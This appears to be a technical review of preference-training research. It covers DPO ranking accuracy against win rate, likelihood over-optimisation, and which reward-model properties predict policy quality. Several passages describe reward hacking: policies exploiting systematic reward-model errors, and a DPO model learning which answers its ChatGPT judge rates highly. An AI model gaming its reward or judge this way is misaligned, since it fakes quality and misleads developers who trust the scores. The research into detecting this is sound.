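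Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in four preference-trained models from 2023 and early 2024: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Zephyr 7B DPO and Tulu 2 7B DPO. The models scored below 60% on most of the common preference datasets they tested. Guessing would give 50% when there are only two responses to rank. Scores on UltraFeedback should be low because it has four responses per prompt, and a model got credit only for putting all four in the right order.

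Chen and colleagues calculated an idealised ranking accuracy to judge how much better the models could have done. They applied the earlier formula for the optimal policy's odds to each pair, using the actual share of raters who prefer each response. The optimal policy ranks a pair correctly if the odds favour the preferred response. Idealised accuracy can be below 100% because the reference model may favour the rejected response strongly enough to outweigh the raters' preference. The table shows results on the AlpacaFarm validation set, with the median idealised accuracy over a range of β values.

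| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Length-normalised accuracy | Length-normalised ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gap between actual and ideal accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. Part of it could be a failure to generalise, since ideal accuracy assumes perfect training on the test pairs.

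A policy can rank responses worse than chance and still generate mostly good ones. Suppose a policy gives one short, poor answer a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over 10,000 good answers. Each good answer has a probability of about 0.01%, so the policy ranks the poor answer above every one of them. Its ranking accuracy on pairs of a good answer and the poor one is zero, but 99% of its samples are good. This happens because ranking accuracy compares individual responses, but how often users see a good answer depends on the total probability of all the good ones. The pairs may also consist of responses that the policy would almost never write, and their order then has little effect on what users see.

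### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues also checked rankings on the training data, where generalisation is not an issue. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and followed 1,000 training pairs. The loss fell steadily and the margins grew, but mostly on pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly. In the Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was overfitting.

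The DPO loss explains this. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response:

c = log [π_ref(rejected | x) / π_ref(preferred | x)]

The loss on the pair can then be written as

loss = −log σ( β × (log [π(preferred | x) / π(rejected | x)] + c) )

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the log-ratio inside the brackets is at least zero. The loss falls as that log-ratio rises, so the ranking is correct exactly when

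loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

If the reference model already has the right order, c is negative and any loss below the starting value of 0.69 is low enough. If it has the wrong order, the required loss drops quickly as c grows. The table uses β = 0.1.

| c | Initial odds in favour of the rejected response | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Predicted preference at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.64 | 52% |
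| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

If both responses have 300 tokens, a c of 20 means the preferred response's tokens are on average only about 6% less probable than the rejected one's. Yet the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the order changes. In the earlier example, where the reference model gave the preferred response 1% and the rejected one 8%, c is 2.08 and the required loss is 0.595. Training had only reduced the loss to 0.626, so the ranking was still wrong.

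The last column of the table gives the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a rater will choose the preferred response. At c = 20, the policy corrects the ranking only if that probability is at least 88%. If 70% of raters prefer the response, perfectly calibrated implicit rewards will give a probability of 70% and leave the pair in the wrong order. A policy can therefore have low ranking accuracy even when it optimizes its training objective correctly, because the objective holds it close to a reference model that ranks responses differently.

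With a smaller β, the policy can rank the pair correctly at a higher loss. At β = 0.01 and c = 20, a loss of 0.60 is enough. But the policy must still shift the log-ratio by 20 units, whatever β is.

These results also suggest caution in comparing the ranking accuracy of different models. DPO leaves most rankings unchanged, so a model's ranking accuracy largely reflects its reference model. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses did not significantly raise the reference model's ranking accuracy either. This makes sense because the model never learns that the rejected responses are worse.

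### The effect of response length

All four models in the first table score below 50% on raw probability and slightly above it after length normalisation, so response length accounts for much of the low raw scores. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.80, and the rejected one has 250 tokens with a geometric mean of 0.78. The preferred response is more probable per token, but its total log-probability is −66.9, compared with −62.1 for the rejected one, so the policy is about 125 times as likely to produce the rejected response. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to learn with DPO were substantially longer than the easy ones and had more ambiguous preference labels.

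This pair would count as correctly ranked if each log-probability were divided by the number of tokens in the response. But 0.80 and 0.78 add up to more than 1, so they can't be a policy's probabilities of sampling the two responses.

Neither the raw nor the normalised figure shows whether the policy prefers the content of the longer answer. The raw figure penalises length even when a model usually writes long answers, because the probability is spread over so many different ones. The normalised figure removes that penalty, but it no longer gives the probability of sampling the answer. Comparing answers of roughly equal length largely avoids the problem.

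### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

Even if the level of ranking accuracy means little, Chen and colleagues found that its changes tracked changes in what Pythia 2.8B generated, but only early in DPO training. At successive points in the run, they measured ranking accuracy and computed a win rate from GPT-4's judgments of 500 sampled responses to training prompts. The two measures rose together at first. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Test loss was also still falling, so ordinary monitoring for overfitting would not have caught the decline.

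In a second experiment, they multiplied c in the loss by a constant between 0 and 2 to weaken or strengthen the reference model's influence, and trained a separate model for each setting. As in the first experiment, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together in models that stayed near the reference model and in opposite directions in models that ended up further from it.

A short calculation shows why they should agree at first. Let δ(y) be the log of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Let w(y) be the chance that this response beats a random sample from the reference model. The policy's win rate against the reference model is the average of w(y) × exp(δ(y)) over reference samples. For small changes exp(δ) is close to 1 + δ, and w averages one half, so

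win rate ≈ ½ + Cov(δ, w)

where Cov is the covariance across reference samples. Now suppose the preference pairs also consist of reference samples, labelled by the same judge. Averaged over such pairs, δ(preferred) − δ(rejected) equals 4 × Cov(δ, w). In DPO that average is the margin divided by β, which gives

win rate ≈ ½ + margin / (4β)

With β = 0.1, an average margin of 0.02 implies a win rate of about 55%. The margin is less closely linked to ranking accuracy, but accuracy also tends to rise as the margin grows, because pairs that were nearly tied under the reference model change order first.

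The approximation becomes less accurate as the policy moves away. When δ is 3, exp(δ) is about 20, while 1 + δ is 4. A few responses whose probability has grown greatly can then dominate the samples, and a dataset collected before training is unlikely to contain them. The result also depends on where the pairs came from. If another model wrote them, the covariance is measured on responses that the policy seldom produces. Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation for the later decline, speculating that optimising the margin too much damages writing abilities that the model acquired in pretraining.

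Their experiment used one dataset and one model size, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar rise and fall in a much larger set of runs. The runs trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses. The losses were DPO, IPO, which pulls the margin toward a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops pushing the margin up once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

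For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. Runs that allowed a large divergence often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates fit

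win rate = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants estimated from the runs. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence for a peak is better than the evidence for this exact formula.

This study found no clear relation between implicit reward accuracy and win rate for either DPO or SLiC. Model size entirely explained a weak positive relation for IPO, because larger models both fit the preference data better and write better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, the relation disappeared. A leaderboard that mixed model sizes could easily give the false impression that ranking accuracy predicts generation quality.

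### Higher likelihood, wider margins and two warning signs

The probabilities of two responses might predict what a policy generates better than their order does. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each, and had them answer 433 varied prompts. They used a reward model to score each answer and a competitor's, then applied a sigmoid to the difference in scores to get a win probability.

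Neither raising the likelihood of preferred responses nor widening the gap between preferred and rejected ones reliably raised the win probability. For DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with worse performance after about 1,000 steps. The best checkpoints often had middling values on both measures. A curve with a single bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. The curve's extra parameter would improve the fit somewhat in any case, but the improvement was similar at both model sizes, and the result held against several competitors. The experiment used only a reward model to judge responses, so it shows a decline in that model's estimate of quality, not directly in people's.

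These results make it harder to treat likelihood displacement, the fall in preferred responses' probability described in the previous section, as simply harmful, because some decline is normal. If the reference model learned to imitate the preferred responses, those responses resemble its own samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that the average of log [π / π_ref] over them is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In the paper's experiments, win rates rose up to a point as this average fell, and then declined.

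Shi and colleagues found a trade-off that may explain why the middle range is best. Models that assigned higher likelihood to preferred responses did better on two tests of factual recall, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When that likelihood dropped, models wrote more varied text, which seemed to help with unfamiliar prompts until the variety became excessive. Many developers, including those of Llama 3.1, add a loss term to keep preferred responses likely. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, this term had little effect on performance unless it changed the likelihood, and raising the likelihood too far could also make performance worse.

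They identified two warning signs of decline, both based on the ten most probable next tokens.

The first is a fall in the entropy of those ten tokens, which means probability is becoming concentrated on fewer of them. Suppose there are only two candidates, with the token from the preferred response at 70% and an alternative at 30%. As training reduces the preferred token's share, entropy rises from 0.88 bits to a maximum of 1 bit at 50–50. If the preferred token then drops to 10%, entropy falls to 0.47 bits because the alternative now dominates. With DPO and IPO, entropy and win probability often started to fall at the same point. Whether entropy is rising or falling matters more than its value, since a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split have the same entropy.

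The hinge loss produced a different failure. Entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten tokens shrank, so the model picked other tokens more often. Such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages mid-answer. Shi and colleagues propose monitoring both quantities and stopping training when they deteriorate. Unlike ranking accuracy, these measures cover tokens that appear in neither response of the pair, and those tokens gain the lost probability.

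### The same model as a ranker and as a generator

A more direct test is to use one model for both ranking and generation. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 and Code Llama models to solve maths and programming problems. A generator wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers marked them right or wrong by checking the final answer or running test cases. They then used DPO to train a second model, the verifier, to prefer the right solutions. The verifier ranked new candidates by the probability it gave them, so its performance depended on ranking accuracy in the sense used here.

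The verifier worked well as a ranker. Its accuracy at choosing the best of 64 candidate solutions rose significantly within 2,000 training updates. But when it had to solve problems itself, its performance deteriorated after a small number of updates, even as it got better at recognising correct solutions.

In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on questions about videos and got the opposite result.

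| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, one random sample | 43.3% |
| Supervised model, most likely token at each step | 57.8% |
| DPO model choosing among 64 samples from the supervised model | about 62% |
| DPO model answering directly | 68.3% |

Here the DPO model was better at generating answers than at ranking them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference between maths and video questions may explain the conflict with *V-STaR*. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. A maths solution is either right or wrong, whereas ChatGPT graded the video answers, and the same version of ChatGPT had labelled the training pairs. The DPO model could therefore improve its score by learning which kinds of answers ChatGPT rates highly. The video model also trained for only about 420 updates, with its best results at around 350. The short training can't be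 the whole explanation, because the decline in *V-STaR* began early.

*V-STaR* followed one model's ranking and generation over time, while the video study compared two ways of using a finished model, one of which depended on another model's candidates. Single samples were right 43% of the time, so a set of 64 probably contained a correct answer to far more than 62% of the questions, and the ranker must often have missed it. The results show that neither ability guarantees the other, but they don't support a general rule about which improves first.

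Ranking ability can still improve generation when developers use it to label new data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit rewards with separately trained reward models, using Gemma and Mistral models. The two were about equally accurate on data like the training set. On data from other sources, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit rewards were 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at worst. These figures are for reward accuracy, since the implicit rewards are relative to the reference model.

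Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also found DPO's implicit rewards less accurate on validation data, at three model sizes with four random seeds each. Their result fits with Lin and colleagues' because the validation set was unusually varied, with comparisons of responses from 241 different pairs of policies, while the training set had 47.

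Lin and colleagues then used each kind of reward to choose preferred and rejected responses for further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit rewards. The separate reward model, the more accurate ranker, produced the better generator only because it ranked fresh responses for the next round of training, so the result doesn't show that a policy's own ranking accuracy would have predicted its win rate.

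### A consistency problem and some newer evidence

So far, the difficulty has been getting from correct rankings to good generation. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) question whether a low preference loss even guarantees correct rankings. They define ranking error on the score that training adjusts, which for DPO is the implicit reward, so their result is about reward accuracy.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can come close to the best possible value of the standard losses and still have a large ranking error. The proof considers a single pair of near-synonymous responses to which every available model gives almost equal scores, say within 0.01 of each other. A model that gives both exactly the same score has a loss of 0.693, within 0.005 of the best available model's 0.688, yet its ranking error is 100% by the paper's rule for ties. Making the responses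 more similar can make the difference in loss arbitrarily small without reducing the ranking error.

This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often such pairs occur. It also assumes a limit on how far any model can separate the two scores. If scores can grow without bound and one model separates them even slightly, multiplying its scores by a large enough number exceeds that limit. Mohri and Zhong describe modern language models' scores as effectively unbounded when they discuss how to choose a margin. Errors between near-synonyms also matter little to users, who would be happy with either response.

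One remedy, SA-DPO, requires a minimum margin between the two responses and makes it smaller when their meanings are similar. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy from 76.6% to 79.0% on pairs with distinct meanings, and from 59.0% to 70.0% on the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B and another dataset, the gains were about 2 percentage points, and the SA-DPO model's generated answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons.

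Here, ranking and generation improved together in a more recent model than Pythia. But this is weak evidence that ranking accuracy predicts generation quality. The comparison used 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, and a small ranking model judged the answers. With one new method and one baseline, we also can't tell whether the higher accuracy caused the better answers or the changed loss caused both.

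The result is easier to interpret when a model fails to learn from the pairs at all. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) applied DPO to Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. When the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 288 pairs of images, the loss ended at 0.691, almost exactly where it started, and the generated images did not improve. DPO on questions about images did improve the model's answers.

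### When ranking accuracy is informative

Ranking accuracy is most useful for comparing checkpoints from the same run, on the same pairs, while the policy is still close to the reference model. Holding the pairs and the reference model constant removes most of the differences that make comparisons between models misleading. There is no published threshold for how close the policy must be. In the Reddit experiments, the peak depended on model size and on the loss, so a KL limit that works for one model may not suit another. Developers can look for the turning point by judging a few hundred samples at intervals, as Chen and colleagues did.

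The calculation linking the margin to the win rate works from any starting policy, as long as the pairs are sampled from that policy and the changes since then are small. A developer can therefore follow the next stretch of training by drawing new pairs from the current checkpoint and measuring changes in log-probability from that checkpoint instead of the original reference model. The labels must also come from the judge whose opinion matters. Chen and colleagues suggest that the point where ranking accuracy and win rate begin to diverge may be a good time to add on-policy data to the training set too.

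Ranking accuracy is also the right measure when the model's job is to rank, as it was for the *V-STaR* verifier. The test pairs should then come from the generator whose answers the model will rank. Results from Lin and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy on familiar responses overstates how well DPO-trained models will judge responses from other sources.

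## Which properties of a reward model predict the policy trained on it

Developers usually choose a reward model by its reward accuracy. Accuracy is a better metric for reward models than for policies, because a reward model's only purpose is to score responses. But it measures only the order of the scores, and some uses of a reward model depend on more than order.

### Order, spacing and level

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. Only the order of the scores within that prompt matters, so doubling them all or adding 10 to each wouldn't change the choice.

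Reinforcement learning also depends on the spacing of the scores. GRPO, for example, changes a response's probability according to how far its score is above or below the average score of a group of sampled responses. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give responses A, B and C. Reward model X scores them 1, 0 and −1, and reward model Y scores them 1, 0.99 and −1. The table shows both sets of scores, rescaled to an average of zero and a variance of one as in standard GRPO, and the optimal policy for each at β = 1.

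| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, rescaled scores | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Y, rescaled scores | 0.71 | 0.70 | −1.41 |
| Optimal policy under X | 72% | 21% | 6% |
| Optimal policy under Y | 47% | 47% | 6% |

Both reward models rank the responses in the same order, so best-of-N selection gives the same result with either. But after rescaling, the gap between A and B is 1.22 under X and only 0.011 under Y. Training with X therefore pushes the policy to prefer A to B, while training with Y mainly pushes it to avoid C. Y's spacing is better if raters find A and B about equally good, and X's is better if they clearly prefer A.

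Other systems apply a fixed threshold, for example by showing users only responses that score above 0.5 and sending the rest to a human reviewer. Which responses pass depends on the level of the scores. With the original scores, one of the three responses would pass under X and two would pass under Y. Adding 10 to every score would make all three pass, but it wouldn't change best-of-N selection or GRPO. Bradley-Terry training leaves the level arbitrary, and it can differ between prompts, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt can be worse than a response that scores 1 on another.

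### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model that orders every pair correctly always picks the best of the N candidates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, extend this to imperfect reward models. They measure error as how often the reward model disagrees with the true order of two responses sampled from the reference model, counting a false tie as half an error. They prove that if this error is small and the reference model is good enough, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate among methods that only sample and score responses.

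Earlier theory found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured the reward model's error as the squared difference between its scores and the true rewards. Doubling every score changes that error without changing which response best-of-N selects. Sriraman and Block measure ordering error instead, but acknowledge that a small ordering error guarantees only a good win rate, not a high average true reward, because the few pairs in the wrong order may differ enormously in quality.

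Best-of-N with a large N can expose rare errors in the reward model. Suppose a policy gives a persuasive wrong answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer above everything else but orders all other responses perfectly. It misorders a random pair only when exactly one of the two responses is the wrong answer, so its accuracy is 98%. But best-of-N returns the wrong answer whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 4% of the time with 4 candidates, 15% with 16, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Accuracy can miss this problem because it averages over typical pairs, while selection from many candidates depends on the few responses with the highest scores. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N whose performance provably doesn't decline as N grows.

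### Accuracy in controlled experiments

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much a policy optimised for the substitute improved by the true standard, as a fraction of the improvement from optimising for the standard directly.

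Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this fraction for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which is harsh for correlations of this size, but their main concern was that reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. The PPO correlation leaves about 59% of the variation unexplained, even though all ten reward models had the same architecture and differed mainly in label noise.

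The choice of test pairs also changed how well accuracy predicted results. Pairs written by the policy's own starting model predicted PPO results slightly better than the original pairs from the benchmark RewardBench (a rank correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.61) but best-of-N results worse (0.64 compared with 0.75). The quality of the responses in a pair mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy at telling a top response from a middling one best predicted PPO results, while accuracy at telling a middling response from a poor one best predicted best-of-N results. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes a policy further than best-of-N does, into a range where only comparisons between good answers matter.

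The choice of test prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. With best-of-N selection, accuracy on coding prompts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with results on coding prompts but only 0.24 with results on maths prompts. Under PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts predicted maths results poorly, with a correlation of 0.15. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two improved prediction slightly.

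Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would mean in an idealised case, where the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Their equations reduce to

real share of an apparent gain = sin²(180° × (accuracy − ½))

If a reward model's errors are noise that is independent of the response, then with 60% accuracy only about 10% of an increase in its score is a real improvement. With 75% accuracy the figure is 50%, and with 90% accuracy it is 90%. Accuracy would then be enough to predict how far a policy's real quality fell short of its score, but in the experiments it wasn't. With one reward model as the standard, quality hardly declined under heavy selection, but with another it fell for nearly all the substitutes, including some with similar accuracy. Such noise can't explain these declines, but systematic errors, which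 the policy learns to exploit, can.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a family of small language models from 2019, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped reward-model training at different points to get a range of accuracies, and for all three qualities the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range.

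This is weak evidence against accuracy as a predictor of policy quality. The most accurate reward models were right only 69% to 77% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about highly accurate ones. The judges of the final policies were also reward models, with accuracies of about 70% to 78%, so they may have missed real improvements. Many of the reward models had middling accuracy and only a few were near the top, so the best policy would often come from a middling one by chance alone. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. They also observed that the reward models behind the best policies gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, but less variable ones for factuality.

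### Benchmarks tested against trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and tested it against human judgments of trained policies. Nine reward models scored the same responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked response became the rejected one. The researchers trained a separate policy with DPO on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes in six days, including votes on comparisons with three unmodified Llama models.

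Accuracy on human preferences best predicted the policies' Arena scores, and the benchmark's correlation with those scores was 0.77. A reward model's accuracy on its worst categories of prompt was a better predictor than its average across categories, possibly because a policy can exploit any weakness. Among these reward models, those with higher scores on the older RewardBench tended to produce policies with lower Arena scores.

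A reward model's ability to rank whole chat models was almost useless for predicting how well the policy trained on it would perform. In the score tables of LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest of nine reward models to people's ranking of 20 chat models on difficult prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it was the least accurate of the nine on individual pairs, at 56.6%, and the policy trained on its choices scored 1173 on the Arena, no better than the original Llama model's 1178. Errors on single responses can average out over thousands of comparisons between chat models, but in DPO each error becomes a wrong training pair.

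The figure of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metric and prompt category, so the best one probably benefited from luck. The experiment's design also favored accuracy as a predictor, because each reward model was used only to choose which responses to label as preferred and rejected, so the spacing of its scores had no effect on training.

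Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested reward models in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, they used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with performance after this selection. They then used 17 reward models to train the same model with PPO. The table gives some of the results.

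| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | After best-of-16 selection | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the final column.

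Very inaccurate reward models clearly harmed the policies trained on them, and the worst of these reward models had been trained on deliberately reversed preferences. But among the nine reasonably good reward models from the policy's own family, higher accuracy brought no visible benefit. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, while PPO results stayed between 59.5 and 60.7.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score in the table was among the worst for PPO. It was built on Llama 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training. All three reward models of this kind gave poor PPO results, despite doing very well at best-of-N selection. Training a Tulu reward model on preference data whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run also hurt results, though less. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks. They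 recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theory of why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the responses that a policy is likely to give. For a prompt x,

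reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − r̄)²

where the average is over responses y sampled from the policy and r̄ is their mean reward. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold without separating the responses any better, so comparisons between reward models require a common scale.

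A simple policy shows why variance limits the speed of learning. Suppose the policy is a lookup table with an adjustable score for each response, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The gradient of the average reward with respect to response y's score is

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

The squares of the gradient's components, summed over all responses, are at most the reward variance, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). The length of the gradient is therefore at most the standard deviation of the rewards. When likely responses all have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

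For neural networks, the researchers also had to rule out the possibility that a tiny gradient grows quickly once training starts. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound applies to improvement in both the true reward and the reward model's score. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the bound only sets a minimum time. The proof also assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples.

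The bound implies that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the policy learns arbitrarily slowly. Suppose a policy gives A and B almost half the time each, and gives C only once in 10,000 responses. The reward variance is 0.25 under reward model X from the earlier example and about 0.0004 under Y, so the minimum learning time is roughly eight times as long under Y. Even if A is much better than B, Y rewards A only slightly more, although it ranks every pair correctly. Moving B's score even closer to A's would slow learning further without reducing accuracy.

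Conversely, training with a reward model that orders almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward quickly if the model scores one good response far above the rest and the policy already gives that response fairly often. Razin, Wang and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is harmful, because at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train a policy well and others train it badly. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. That could explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models failed with a Tulu policy, but their experiment didn't test this.

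Rescaling only partly solves the problem. If a group of sampled responses contains only As and Bs, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes Y's gap of 0.01 as large as X's gap of 1, but it would magnify a meaningless difference just as much. If the group also contains a C, most of the rescaled spread separates C from A and B, and the gap between A and B stays small.

To test the theory, the researchers treated ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with poorly separated scores by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the reward models were on a common scale.

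| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself, even though the policy was judged by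 ArmoRM's scores.

That advantage faded with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also diverged less from the starting policy for a given improvement. Variance is therefore most useful for predicting early progress, and accuracy matters more as training continues. The correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which combined perfect accuracy with artificially low variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as a reason why accuracy looked like such a poor predictor.

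A second experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train smaller Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that produced the largest true improvement varied from policy to policy. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains by its own scores. But it was inaccurate, so it didn't produce the largest true improvement.

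The results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues on whether developers should measure accuracy on the policy's own responses. In the Pythia experiments, reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's responses produced poor policies. The difference probably comes from what caused the reward models' errors. Wen and colleagues corrupted labels at random, which should reduce accuracy on responses from any source. In the Pythia experiments, the reward models had learned from different kinds of responses, so accuracy on one kind did not reliably predict accuracy on another. A developer who downloads someone else's reward model is more likely to face this second situation.

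### A calibrated judge as the reward

Wen and colleagues also found that the expected calibration error of their reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with PPO results. The low correlation is unsurprising for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores. Their PPO runs had no KL penalty, so rescaling the scores wouldn't have changed the optimal policy there either. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether calibration matters.

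Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran a more direct test by training a policy on calibrated probabilities. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the judge that produces these probabilities. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8-27B with an added output layer that takes the model's internal state as input. Given a maths problem and an answer, the judge outputs a probability that the answer is correct, without generating any text. Agnihotri and Kapoor average its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", apply Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and use the resulting probability directly as the reward.

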